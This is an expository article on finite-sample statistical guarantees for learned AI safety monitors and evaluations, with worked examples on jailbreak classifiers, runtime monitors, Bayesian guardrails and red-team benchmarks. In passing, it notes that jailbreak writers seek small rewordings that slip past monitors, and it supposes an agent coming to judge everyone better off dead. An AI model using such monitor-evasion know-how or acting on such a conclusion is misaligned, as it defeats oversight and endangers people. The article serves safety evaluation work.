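# Finite-sample assurance for learned safety monitors and evaluations

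## Learned monitors, error rates and what a guarantee states

A learned safety monitor is a trained system that scores another system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. AI developers use such monitors to catch requests to language models for help with weapons, and engineers have built them to warn test pilots. Someone has to decide from a limited number of test cases whether the monitor works well enough to rely on. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of inferring general rules from examples, offers two kinds of theorem that look relevant. One kind describes what happens to a learning method as its data grow without limit, and the other, called a finite-sample guarantee, holds for the number of cases actually observed. The difference matters because no developer has unlimited data. A theorem of either kind may also concern something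 other than the monitor in use.

### A monitor for dangerous requests

A company that offers a chatbot to the public might use a second trained model, the request monitor, to screen requests before the chatbot answers. The monitor reads each request and gives it a score between 0 and 1, higher for requests that look like attempts to get help with, say, a chemical weapon. If the score exceeds a threshold of 0.8, the company's software refuses the request.

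The request monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous requests on which it raises no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests on which it raises one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cannot increase false alarms or reduce misses, so the company trades one rate against the other. Other fields use the same terms with small changes. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), for example, a miss is an unsafe test trajectory with no alert by a set time before the failure. To estimate either rate, the company needs an evaluation, meaning a set of test requests and a rule for scoring the outcome of each.

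Overall accuracy cannot replace the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published figures for monitors of this type. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops the model's reply once the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without them, and refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions, with thresholds set to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The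 final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

These numbers only approximate the two rates. The 95% measures the chatbot and its classifiers together, since the chatbot refuses some attempts by itself. The 0.05% includes every alarm, correct or not. If one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous and the monitor caught them all, a fifth of the alarms would be correct and the false-alarm rate would be 0.04%. The flag rate also doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges the monitor misses, since a monitor that flagged 0.05% of traffic at random would have the same flag rate.

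### The method, the trained monitor and the evaluation

Assurance for "a classifier" can refer to the training method or to the classifier it produces. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) distinguishes a classification algorithm, which is a procedure that takes in training data and outputs a classifier, from the classifier, which is the particular function it outputs. For the request monitor, the method is the company's whole process, from how it collects labelled requests to the training code. The trained monitor is one set of learned parameters with one threshold. The evaluation is separate from both and can be faulty even when they are sound. If its graders mislabel 2% of the test cases, the measured error can be off by 2 percentage points, however many cases the company adds.

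A theorem about a training recipe covers the monitors it would produce across all the training sets it might receive, but a developer has one training set and deploys one monitor. Consistency is a property of the recipe, meaning that its error converges to the best achievable as data grow without limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning* that consistency gives no upper bound on the error of the predictor a developer has actually trained, though they add that a validation set can always supply an estimate.

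One problem with a guarantee that the error rate tends to zero is that it doesn't limit the error after any particular number of training cases. Suppose recipe A produces monitors with an error rate of 1/n after n training cases, while recipe B produces monitors that are always wrong until n reaches a billion and match recipe A's from then on. The error tends to zero for both recipes, but after 738 training cases, recipe A's monitor errs about once in 738 requests and recipe B's errs on all of them. Under a finite-sample guarantee, the error rate after n cases is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the error rate the developer is willing to allow, and δ (delta) is the probability that the procedure produces a monitor that exceeds it. Because the guarantee specifies n, a developer can check whether she has enough cases.

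Some theorems about methods do take the finite form. The best-known framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984; "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives the simplest result. Suppose a learner has N candidate predictors, at least one of which makes no errors at all. If the learner picks a candidate with no training errors, then ln(N/δ)/ε training cases are enough.

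With a million candidates, and ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 337 labelled cases, which is practical. But a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, for which the formula gives about 220 billion labelled cases. The theorem is still true at that size, but it is useless to a company with a few thousand labelled requests, and its assumption of a flawless candidate would be hard to defend anyway.

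Testing the finished monitor avoids this, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many candidates the training procedure could have produced. However, the result applies only to that monitor. If the company retrains it or changes the threshold, it has a new monitor, which the old test does not automatically cover.

### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed monitor

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) defines a classifier's true error as the probability that it errs on a case drawn from the underlying distribution. Nobody can observe it, because the distribution is unknown. The observed error is the share of mistakes on a sample. For the request monitor's miss rate, the distribution is over dangerous requests in real use, and the sample is a set of dangerous test requests.

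The standard link between the two comes from Wassily Hoeffding, who proved it in 1963. If the n test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning separate draws from one unchanging distribution, and the monitor was fixed before the draw, then

P(|observed error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof adds up the n deviations of the cases' outcomes from the true error, multiplies the sum by a positive number λ and exponentiates. The result is large whenever the observed error is far above the true one, and Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Because the cases are independent, the average of this exponential is the product of n separate averages, each at most exp(λ²/8). Setting λ = 4ε gives the smallest bound, exp(−2nε²). Doubling this bound covers deviations in the other direction as well.

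To find the number of cases needed, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Then ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689, and dividing by 2ε² = 0.005 gives 737.8. So with 738 held-out cases, the observed error is within 5 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. In this formula ε is the gap between the two errors, so the upper bound on the true error is the observed error plus ε. If the request monitor misses 22 of 738 dangerous requests, about 3%, the company can report a true miss rate of at most 8% at that confidence.

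By this formula, tightening the tolerance adds far more cases than raising the confidence level. At a tolerance of 5 points, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the count from 738 to 1,521. At 95% confidence, narrowing the tolerance from 5 points to 1 point raises it from 738 to 18,445, and a tolerance of a tenth of a point requires more than 1.8 million cases.

The square-root bound is wider than necessary because it allows for the worst case whatever the sample looks like. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 cases, it puts the true error rate between 26% and 50% at 90% confidence, while an exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. The exact method's advantage grows as the observed error rate approaches zero, and is largest when a test has no failures.

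The 738 cases must also all be dangerous requests. If one in a thousand requests were dangerous and the company sampled 738 at random from its traffic, there would be a 48% chance that the sample contained no dangerous requests. The test would then provide no evidence about misses, though it would provide plenty about false alarms. Collecting 738 dangerous requests this way would mean labelling roughly 738,000 requests. Writing dangerous requests on purpose would be quicker, but it would make it harder to justify the assumption that the test cases come from the same distribution as real ones.

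### Where the assumptions enter

Langford treats independent draws as the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and the strength of every result depends on it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it a rather strong assumption, justified in many applications but not in all. Handwritten digits from many different people satisfy it well enough, but chemical compounds in drug discovery do not, because researchers pick by hand which compounds to test. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's standard framework also assumes that the distribution is fixed over time, which can fail independently of the first assumption.

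Dangerous test requests resemble the compounds more than the digits. Suppose the company's 738 requests are rewordings of nine templates, 82 to a template, and the monitor either catches every rewording of a template or misses them all. The company has at most nine independent observations. With n = 9, the same formula gives a margin of 45 percentage points instead of 5.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. and requires only that every ordering of the cases be equally likely. If the company picks 738 requests at random from a log without repeats, the picks are exchangeable but not independent, because each one changes what is left. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for this kind of sampling, as a statement about the error rate over the log, but it does not hold for exchangeable cases in general. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether all of a month's dangerous requests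 use a trick the monitor always catches or one it always misses. Every ordering of those requests is equally likely, and each has a 50% chance of being missed, but the observed miss rate will be 0% or 100% no matter how many the company collects. Some other guarantees need only exchangeability, including some on-average guarantees for alarm thresholds, which bound the error rate averaged over the calibration sets that could have been drawn.

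The remaining condition is that the monitor must not depend on the test cases, so it has to be tested on held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training or choosing it. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends only on which half of the interval a number falls in. Their classifier stores the label of every training point and labels everything else "upper half". It makes no errors on its training data but mislabels half of all new inputs. Applying Hoeffding's formula to its 738 training cases would wrongly give 95% confidence that its true error was below 5%. The same restriction applies in control engineering, where *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) bounds how often a simulated system leaves a set of states meant to contain it. The bound requires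 the set to be chosen independently of the evaluation samples.

A milder breach occurs when a developer tests several finished monitors on the same held-out cases and keeps the best. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David correct for this by replacing ln(2/δ) in the bound with ln(2r/δ), where r is the number of candidates. The bound then covers every candidate at once, provided all were settled before anyone looked at the held-out data. If the company compares 20 versions of the request monitor, its 738 cases give a margin of 6.7 points, and restoring the margin of 5 takes 1,337 cases, fewer than twice as many. The correction holds only if the company counts every version it tested, including those it discarded.

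### What the 95% refers to

The probability in the request monitor's guarantee is over possible draws of the test set. Before the company draws its cases, there is at most a 5% chance that the observed and true miss rates will differ by 5 points or more. The true miss rate is fixed, so once the cases are drawn, the stated range either contains it or does not. The result therefore does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true miss rate is below 8%. Langford states that all the randomness in his results comes from the draw of the data. His exact test-set bound is so tight that, for a classifier with a large enough true error, it does fail in about a fraction δ of draws.

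The probability that this particular monitor is safe depends on how common safe monitors were before testing, which the test does not measure. Suppose a company's recipe yields 1,000 monitors, of which 10 are safe. Its test passes every safe monitor and wrongly passes one unsafe monitor in twenty, the most that 95% confidence allows. About 50 unsafe monitors pass along with the 10 safe ones, so a monitor that passes has only about a 17% chance of being safe. At 99.9% confidence, about one unsafe monitor would pass, and that chance would rise to about 91%. If the recipe yielded mostly safe monitors, a monitor that passed even the 95% test would very probably be safe. Hoeffding's inequality is the same in all these cases because it makes no assumption about where the monitor came from.

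## Learners proved right in the limit

A held-out test gives evidence about one finished monitor. A developer might hope for some assurance earlier, from a theorem about the training method. Many methods have been proved consistent, but such a proof can hold even for a method that does nothing most people would call learning.

### A monitor that only memorises

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a learner called Memorize, which stores every training case with its label. When a new input matches a stored one, Memorize returns the stored label, or the majority label if that input was stored with different labels. For every other input it returns a fixed default. Used as a monitor with "safe" as the default, Memorize raises an alarm only on inputs already labelled unsafe.

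Memorize is consistent whenever the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose each input has one correct label, so Memorize errs only on inputs it has not stored. Under any distribution, some finite list of inputs carries at least 99% of the probability. Each input on the list has a positive chance of appearing in every draw, so with enough draws all of them will almost certainly have appeared, and after that the error is at most 1%. The same argument works for any smaller error rate above zero. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that countability is essential. The memorising classifier of the previous section failed because its inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, where random draws practically never repeat.

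Finite texts are countable, so the consistency theorem covers a Memorize monitor for chatbot requests. To see what the theorem is worth, suppose there are one million possible requests, all equally likely. A given request fails to appear in n independent draws with probability

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n/1,000,000).

Memorize misses an unsafe request exactly when it has not stored that request, so its expected miss rate is the probability that it has not stored a given unsafe request. It misses about 90% of unsafe requests after 100,000 observations, 37% after one million, and 5% after three million. At every stage, it makes no errors on its training data and raises no false alarms.

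With a billion equally likely requests, reaching a 5% miss rate would take three billion observations. Real requests are far more varied, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words. The consistency proof holds in all these cases.

A small held-out test reveals the problem. If the company tests the monitor trained on 100,000 observations with 20 freshly drawn unsafe requests, it should expect about 18 misses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20 cases give a margin of 30 percentage points at 95% confidence, so 18 misses put the true miss rate at about 60% or higher. Testing would also show Memorize's improvement with more data, with a miss rate near 5% after three million observations. The company could rely on that figure as long as new requests came from the same million in the same proportions.

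### What the required number of cases depends on

Consistency is the weakest of three guarantees that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compare. All three concern how the learned predictor does against a reference predictor h, which can be any member of some collection of candidates. Once the number of training cases reaches m, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error of the learned predictor ≤ true error of h + ε.

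The guarantees differ in what m is allowed to depend on.

| Guarantee | m may depend on | A collection for which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | ε and δ | Straight lines separating safe from unsafe cases on two measured features |
| Nonuniform learnability | ε, δ and the reference predictor h | Polynomial curves of any degree on the same features |
| Consistency | ε, δ, h and the data distribution | Every possible labelling of finite texts, learned by Memorize |

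Under PAC learnability, a developer can work out the required sample size m before she collects any data. Under nonuniform learnability, m depends on which predictor turns out to be best, which she does not know in advance. Under consistency, m also depends on the distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that only PAC learnability is a useful definition for someone who wants to know how many cases to collect.

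Where a method falls in the table can depend on what the developer knows about the inputs. If the company knew that only a million requests were possible, Memorize would have a PAC guarantee. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 ways to label a million requests, and one of them is correct. The previous section's formula for a collection with a flawless candidate, ln(N/δ)/ε, then gives about 13.9 million cases when ε and δ are both 0.05. That many cases are enough for any distribution over the million requests, but without a limit on the number of possible requests, no number of cases is enough for every distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that one cannot tell from a finite sample whether it contains half of the possible inputs or a hundredth of them.

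### No rule works at a fixed count on every distribution

More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. In 1982 Luc Devroye published a theorem that any classification rule can have an arbitrarily bad probability of error at a finite sample size. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's version, for any rule, any number of cases n and any ε above zero, there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors but the rule's expected error is greater than 1/2 − ε. With two labels, random guessing has an error of 1/2.

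For any learning rule and any number of training cases, there is a problem on which the rule's expected error is close to one half. Suppose there are K equally likely inputs and a fair coin toss decides the correct label of each. The n training cases include labels for at most n of the inputs, and those labels carry no information about the rest. The rule is right half the time on the rest, so its expected error is at least (1 − n/K)/2. This bound is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one labelling must give an expected error at least that large. With 100,000 training cases and five million inputs, that error is at least 49%.

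The theorem is compatible with consistency because the bad distribution is chosen after n is fixed. With many more training cases, the rule may do well on those five million inputs, but it will then do badly on some larger set. The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels an input by majority vote among the k most similar training cases. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that it is consistent for every distribution, provided k grows with the sample size but more slowly. Its error can still fall arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distribution.

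Critics object that such worst-case results rest on artificial distributions that never arise in practice. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf grant that assumptions such as smoothness, meaning that similar inputs tend to have the same label, can greatly improve the guarantees. They add that these guarantees can mislead when the assumptions fail. The smoothness assumption is suspect for a safety monitor because people who write jailbreaks look for small changes to a request that get it past the monitor.

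Hoeffding's inequality is consistent with Devroye's theorem because it guarantees only that a fixed monitor's error can be measured accurately, even if that error is 49%. Guaranteeing that training will produce a low error requires restricting either the distribution or what the learned monitor is compared with.

### Choosing among many candidate monitors

PAC theory restricts the comparison. The learned monitor has to do nearly as well as the best member of a chosen collection, and nothing is promised about how good that best member is. The simplest collection is a finite one. Suppose the company fixes a million candidate monitors before it sees the data, then keeps whichever makes the fewest errors on n labelled cases. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality for N candidates,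 this gives

P(some candidate's observed error is off by ε or more) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²), the correction the previous section used for 20 versions of the request monitor. With a million candidates, and ε and δ both 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5 and n is 3,501. One fixed monitor needed 738 cases for the same accuracy. A million candidates therefore need fewer than five times as many cases as one, because n grows only with the logarithm of N.

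Learning theorists call this property uniform convergence. It means that, with high probability, every candidate's observed error is close to its true error at the same time. Sterkenburg calls it "what you see is what you get". It lets the company choose a monitor and assess it on the same cases. It also limits how much worse the chosen monitor can be than the best of the million. The chosen monitor's true error is at most its observed error plus ε. Its observed error is no higher than the best candidate's, which is itself at most ε above the best candidate's true error. The gap between the two true errors is therefore at most 2ε, or 10 percentage points with 3,501 cases. Reducing it to 5 points takes 14,004 cases.

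If the best of the million candidates errs on 40% of cases, the chosen one may err on 50%. Sterkenburg calls such guarantees model-relative because they depend on the collection the developer started with. Uniform convergence at least lets the developer detect a poor collection, because the chosen monitor's observed error will also be high. The developer can then start again with different candidates.

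Infinite collections need a different measure of size. A collection shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of those inputs, some member produces it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, is the size of the largest set a collection can shatter. For example, the company could make infinitely many monitors from one scoring model by moving the alarm threshold. These monitors can label any single request either way, but given two requests with different scores, no threshold raises an alarm on only the lower-scoring one. The collection therefore has a VC dimension of 1.

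The VC dimension matters because, on a finite sample, members that assign the same labels are indistinguishable. On 20 requests with different scores, the infinitely many thresholds produce only 21 labellings out of 1,048,576 conceivable ones. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof imagines a second sample of the same size, which nobody has to collect, and compares each member's errors on the two samples. The comparison involves only 2n inputs, so a finite count of labellings can take the place of N in the bound. When the VC dimension d is finite, that count grows far more slowly than exp(−2nε²) shrinks. In the sharper modern form that Sterkenburg gives, the margin at n cases is

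ε = c √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant. What he and others call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning adds the converse: if the VC dimension is infinite, uniform convergence fails and no number of cases gives a PAC guarantee.

The VC dimension need not follow the number of adjustable parameters. Sine curves with a single adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can reproduce labellings of arbitrarily large sets. Modern neural networks have finite but enormous VC dimensions, so bounds based on VC dimension are usually vacuous for them. Sterkenburg (2024) acknowledges in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the theory seems unable to explain why deep networks do well on new data.

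Structural risk minimisation, another of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's methods, is a partial remedy for collections too rich for PAC learning. It divides the collection into a sequence of families, each with finite VC dimension, and picks the predictor with the smallest sum of observed error and a penalty that is larger for richer families. After training, the developer knows which family the chosen predictor came from, so she can put an upper limit on its true error at the actual n if she can bound the VC dimensions and the constant c. She cannot calculate in the same way how far it falls short of the best predictor, because that depends on which family contains the best one, which she does not know.

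Sterkenburg compares this method with treating the whole collection as one family, using 100 nested families with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. This method's margin is a little over half as wide if the chosen predictor comes from the 25th family, and only about 2% wider if it comes from the 100th. He argues that penalising richness is therefore a sensible bet even for someone with no view on whether the truth is simple.

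Some such penalty seems necessary. Sterkenburg proves that if a collection of predictors has infinite VC dimension, picking the one with the fewest training errors does not learn the collection nonuniformly. For each n, his proof uses 2n equally likely inputs whose labels agree with a reference predictor two times in three and are otherwise wrong. Most of the sampled inputs appear only once, and a learner that minimises training errors copies their labels, including the wrong ones. With probability greater than 1/45, its true error exceeds the reference predictor's by at least 1/48, and these bounds stay the same however large n becomes.

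### The dispute over limit theorems

One reason to value consistency is that it serves as a minimal requirement, which Sterkenburg, following the statistician Peter Grünwald, calls a sanity check. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the right label is always "positive" but 10% of labels are flipped at random, so the best classifier errs on 10% of cases. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training case errs when either that label or the new case's label is flipped, but not both, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The extra 8 percentage points remain however much data the rule gets, and a proof of inconsistency reveals this kind of defect.

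Still, a developer with a fixed budget might do well to use the inconsistent rule, because an error of 18% today is better than a rival's 30%, even if the rival would eventually reach 10%. Consistency is also easy to achieve. Like recipe B in the previous section, a method can do anything for the first billion cases and still be consistent. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David similarly advise against preferring one algorithm to another based on consistency alone.

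Vapnik defended asymptotic theory differently. He asked why anyone needs it if the goal is to build algorithms from a limited number of observations, and answered that a theory has to be developed in terms of some concepts (quoted in Sapir, 2022, *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data*). The history of his own theory supports him, because studying the limit identified the right quantity for finite samples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for consistency when a learner minimises training errors. The search for collections with this property led to the VC dimension, which then appeared in bounds that hold at a specific sample size n.

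Sapir is unpersuaded, objecting that practitioners have one finite training set and an urgent decision to make, while the theory assumes that the training set can grow indefinitely. That is a good objection to consistency but not to statistical learning theory as a whole, because neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the bound for a million candidates requires any further cases. Sapir's other complaint, that the theory assumes a fixed probability distribution, applies to the finite results too. Vapnik's defence explains why a theorist should study consistency, but it gives a developer no reason to trust a monitor because its training method is consistent.

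Philosophers have had a version of the same argument. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni introduced philosophers to statistical learning theory and treated the problem of induction as a question about which methods are reliable. According to Sterkenburg, the only property they mention to show that structural risk minimisation is reliable is its consistency for every distribution. Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson criticised this in a 2008 review and drew attention to the method's finite-sample bounds. Sterkenburg sides with them. He leaves open whether consistency is a minimal kind of justification, because the bounds at a given sample size are a stronger one. The critics seem to me to have the stronger argument, since Memorize is also consistent for every distribution.

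Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, make a more radical criticism of both kinds of theorem. They argue that a machine has learned a probability only if its estimates converge and it can also derive that convergence from the recorded data. No finite record can establish that data are i.i.d., so they consider a guarantee that starts from that assumption circular. For a held-out test, however, a developer can sometimes make the assumption true by drawing the test cases at random, with replacement, from a fixed log. The objection still applies to future requests, since this sampling can't ensure that next month's requests will resemble the log. Kim and Kang's positive result is little help here because it concerns the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised corpus.

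### Reading a guarantee after the data are in

Sterkenburg cautions that finite-sample guarantees have their own difficulty, because their probability is over samples not yet drawn. Once a developer has a particular monitor and its observed error, the guarantee alone does not entail that the monitor's true error is probably low. The developer needs a further step of reasoning to conclude that, and Sterkenburg mentions two, based on the ideas of the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman.

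Fisher's argument is that either the two errors are close or something exceptional happened in the draw, and that it is reasonable to dismiss the exceptional case. Neyman's argument is that, over many decisions, someone who always acts as if the errors were close will go wrong only a small fraction of the time. The earlier example of 1,000 monitors shows a weakness in both arguments. The test misled the company in only about 5% of cases, which is consistent with Neyman's argument. Yet about 50 of the 60 monitors that passed were unsafe, so for those 60 the exceptional explanation was usually true. Testing on held-out data does not remove the difficulty, as Sterkenburg notes, because the bound for a held-out test is a guarantee of the same kind.

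A company that compares several monitors has to count every one it tested. In an extreme case, it could try to evade this rule by waiting until the data are in and then defining a collection that contains only the predictor that fits them best. Philosophers call this the subfamily problem. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee covers only collections chosen before sampling. A developer who wants others to believe her bound should therefore record her candidates before she looks at the data.

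### A Markov-model monitor for autonomous systems

Limit theorems still appear in proposals for safety monitors. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) consider systems such as an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor receives noisy camera readings and must estimate the risk, the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle within a set number of time steps. If the risk exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

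Their method represents the system as a hidden Markov model. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states, which the monitor cannot observe directly, and the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. They define the ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest mean squared error given the readings. Even this monitor can be wrong on a particular approach, because two different situations may produce the same readings.

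The developers do not know the transition probabilities, so they assign an interval to each one. The monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within the intervals would produce. For example, if a vehicle may have moved to a safe spot or a dangerous one, the camera cannot distinguish them, and the probability of the dangerous spot is between 10% and 30%, the monitor reports 30%. Skurka and colleagues prove that if every interval contains the true probability, the monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor would. They start with wide intervals, narrow them using simulated runs, and use further tests to find where the model needs more refinement. They also prove that this process converges to an optimal model as the refinements continue.

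These results assume that the system behaves like a hidden Markov model, that the developers know its states and which transitions are possible, and that simulated runs have the same probabilities as real operation. The paper suggests using domain knowledge, such as Newtonian physics, to determine the states and possible transitions. Neither proof covers a vehicle that can do something the model has no transition for.

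Even if the assumptions hold, convergence does not ensure that the intervals contain the true probabilities after any particular number of runs. Suppose a vehicle at a junction turns towards the runway 1% of the time. In 100 simulated visits, there is a 37% chance that it never turns that way. If the learning procedure then narrows the interval to 0–0.5%, the monitor will understate the risk, and the proof that the monitor is cautious no longer applies.

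Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every transition could replace the limit theorem with a finite-sample one. For a model with 1,000 transitions, a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence in all of them together requires 2,120 visits to each state. But an interval from 0 to 6% for an event with a true probability of 1% could produce many false alarms, and the simulator least often visits the rare states that matter most for safety. In experiments by Skurka and colleagues, their monitors reached a level of safety and accuracy that monitors trained without a model on the same data did not match. This is useful evidence about their benchmarks at the sample sizes they used, and it does not depend on the convergence proof.

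### Agents that are safe in the limit

An early error can do more damage when the learner acts than when it only classifies. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a 2019 Alignment Forum post, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen imagined an agent that correctly learns from its observations what people value. Such an agent could presumably come to believe almost anything about human values, given the right evidence, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of producing that sequence. The probability that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. It may still be safe in the limit, because bit flips are rare in the long run and a competent learner can allow for them.

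Cohen was asking whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit, and did not think the cosmic rays themselves were worth worrying about. The argument rules out only a probability of exactly 1, so designers can still aim for a guarantee that the agent is safe throughout its life with probability 1 − δ, for some very small δ. An agent that does something catastrophic on its first day and behaves perfectly afterwards still counts as safe in the limit.

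Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, replied by pointing to regret bounds. An agent's regret is how much less utility it is expected to achieve than the best policy would have achieved over the same period, had that policy known the environment from the start, so early mistakes count in full. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the best policy would achieve 1, and a catastrophe leaves 0. If the agent causes a catastrophe with probability p, its expected utility is at most 1 − p and its regret is at least p. A proof that regret is at most 0.01 would then show that the probability of catastrophe is at most 1%.

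Regret bounds of this type are hard to get when some mistakes are irreversible. If an agent must choose between two levers, one of them fatal, and can only find out which by pulling one, it will pull the fatal lever half the time on average, whatever its learning method. A policy that knows the environment never will. Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no such traps, or that the agent can start again after each episode. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy instead lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that ruins the agent's long-run prospects, and must take a best action with at least some minimum probability. Safety in the early period therefore depends largely on the advisor, and the bound no longer holds if a human advisor can be fooled into pulling the wrong lever. The analysis also covers only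 finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses about which environment the agent is in.

### A Bayesian guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, contains one theorem about the limit and another that holds throughout learning. It proposes a guardrail, which checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail uses a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Each hypothesis also has a posterior probability, which is its probability after Bayes' rule has been used to account for the data. Simply averaging the harm estimates could hide a high estimate from a hypothesis that is unlikely but true. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic,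 by maximising the product of its posterior probability and its probability of harm.

Given enough i.i.d. data, the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm provably predicts at least as much harm as the true hypothesis. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on a countable list with a positive prior probability and that the data can distinguish it from its rivals. Under these assumptions, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior. The selected hypothesis then has a posterior no larger than the true one's but a product at least as large, so its probability of harm must be at least as large.

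A guardrail that is only guaranteed to work "eventually" may fail before then. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.1% under hypothesis A and 50% under hypothesis B. B is true but has a prior of only 1 in 10,000. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its probability of harm gives about 0.001 for A and 0.00005 for B, so the guardrail relies on A and allows the action. Suppose also that each ordinary observation is a yes-or-no event with probability 50% under A and 60% under B. If evidence accumulates at the average rate, B's product overtakes A's after about 150 observations. In a real application nobody would know that number, because it depends on which hypothesis is true.

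The theorem for data that are not i.i.d. has no such waiting period. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below a floor of δ times its prior. The proof uses the reciprocal of that posterior. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the reciprocal's expected value does not increase, and an extension of Markov's inequality limits the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value. A guardrail can therefore consider every hypothesis whose posterior is above the floor and use the highest probability of harm among them. In the example, with δ at 0.05, the floor is 5 in a million. B has at least a 95% chance of always staying above it, and as long as it does, the guardrail will put the risk at 50% or more, starting with the first action.

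The drawback is caution, because any hypothesis above the floor can block an action, however badly it has predicted so far. The developers also need a lower limit on the prior of the true hypothesis, which they cannot identify. If the prior favours short descriptions, and the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior may be about 2 to the power of −1,000. The floor is then so low that many absurd hypotheses will exceed it, and the guardrail may block almost everything. Both theorems also assume that the list of hypotheses includes the true one, that harm is correctly defined, and that the posteriors are exact. A neural network would only approximate those posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn their theorems into a practical guardrail.

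## A red-team benchmark with no failures

Without a usable theorem about training, developers test the finished model. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful replies, often with a fixed set of attack prompts called a benchmark. Suppose a company runs AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, and its chatbot gives no harmful reply. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate is probably higher, and the company needs to know how high it could be. The same calculation applies to a monitor that catches all 520 dangerous requests in a test, except that a failure is a missed request instead of a harmful reply.

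### The exact bound

If each prompt independently produces a harmful reply with probability p, a clean result on n prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a true rate of 1%, that is about 0.5%, so a clean result would be a considerable surprise. With a true rate of 0.1% it is 59%. The upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly δ:

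(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, zero failures in 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful replies, or one in 174 prompts. Zero failures in 2,100 prompts lower the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701. These bounds are one-sided, which suits a company concerned only about the rate being too high. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between both ends and raises the 0.57% bound to 0.71%, so a report should state which kind it uses.

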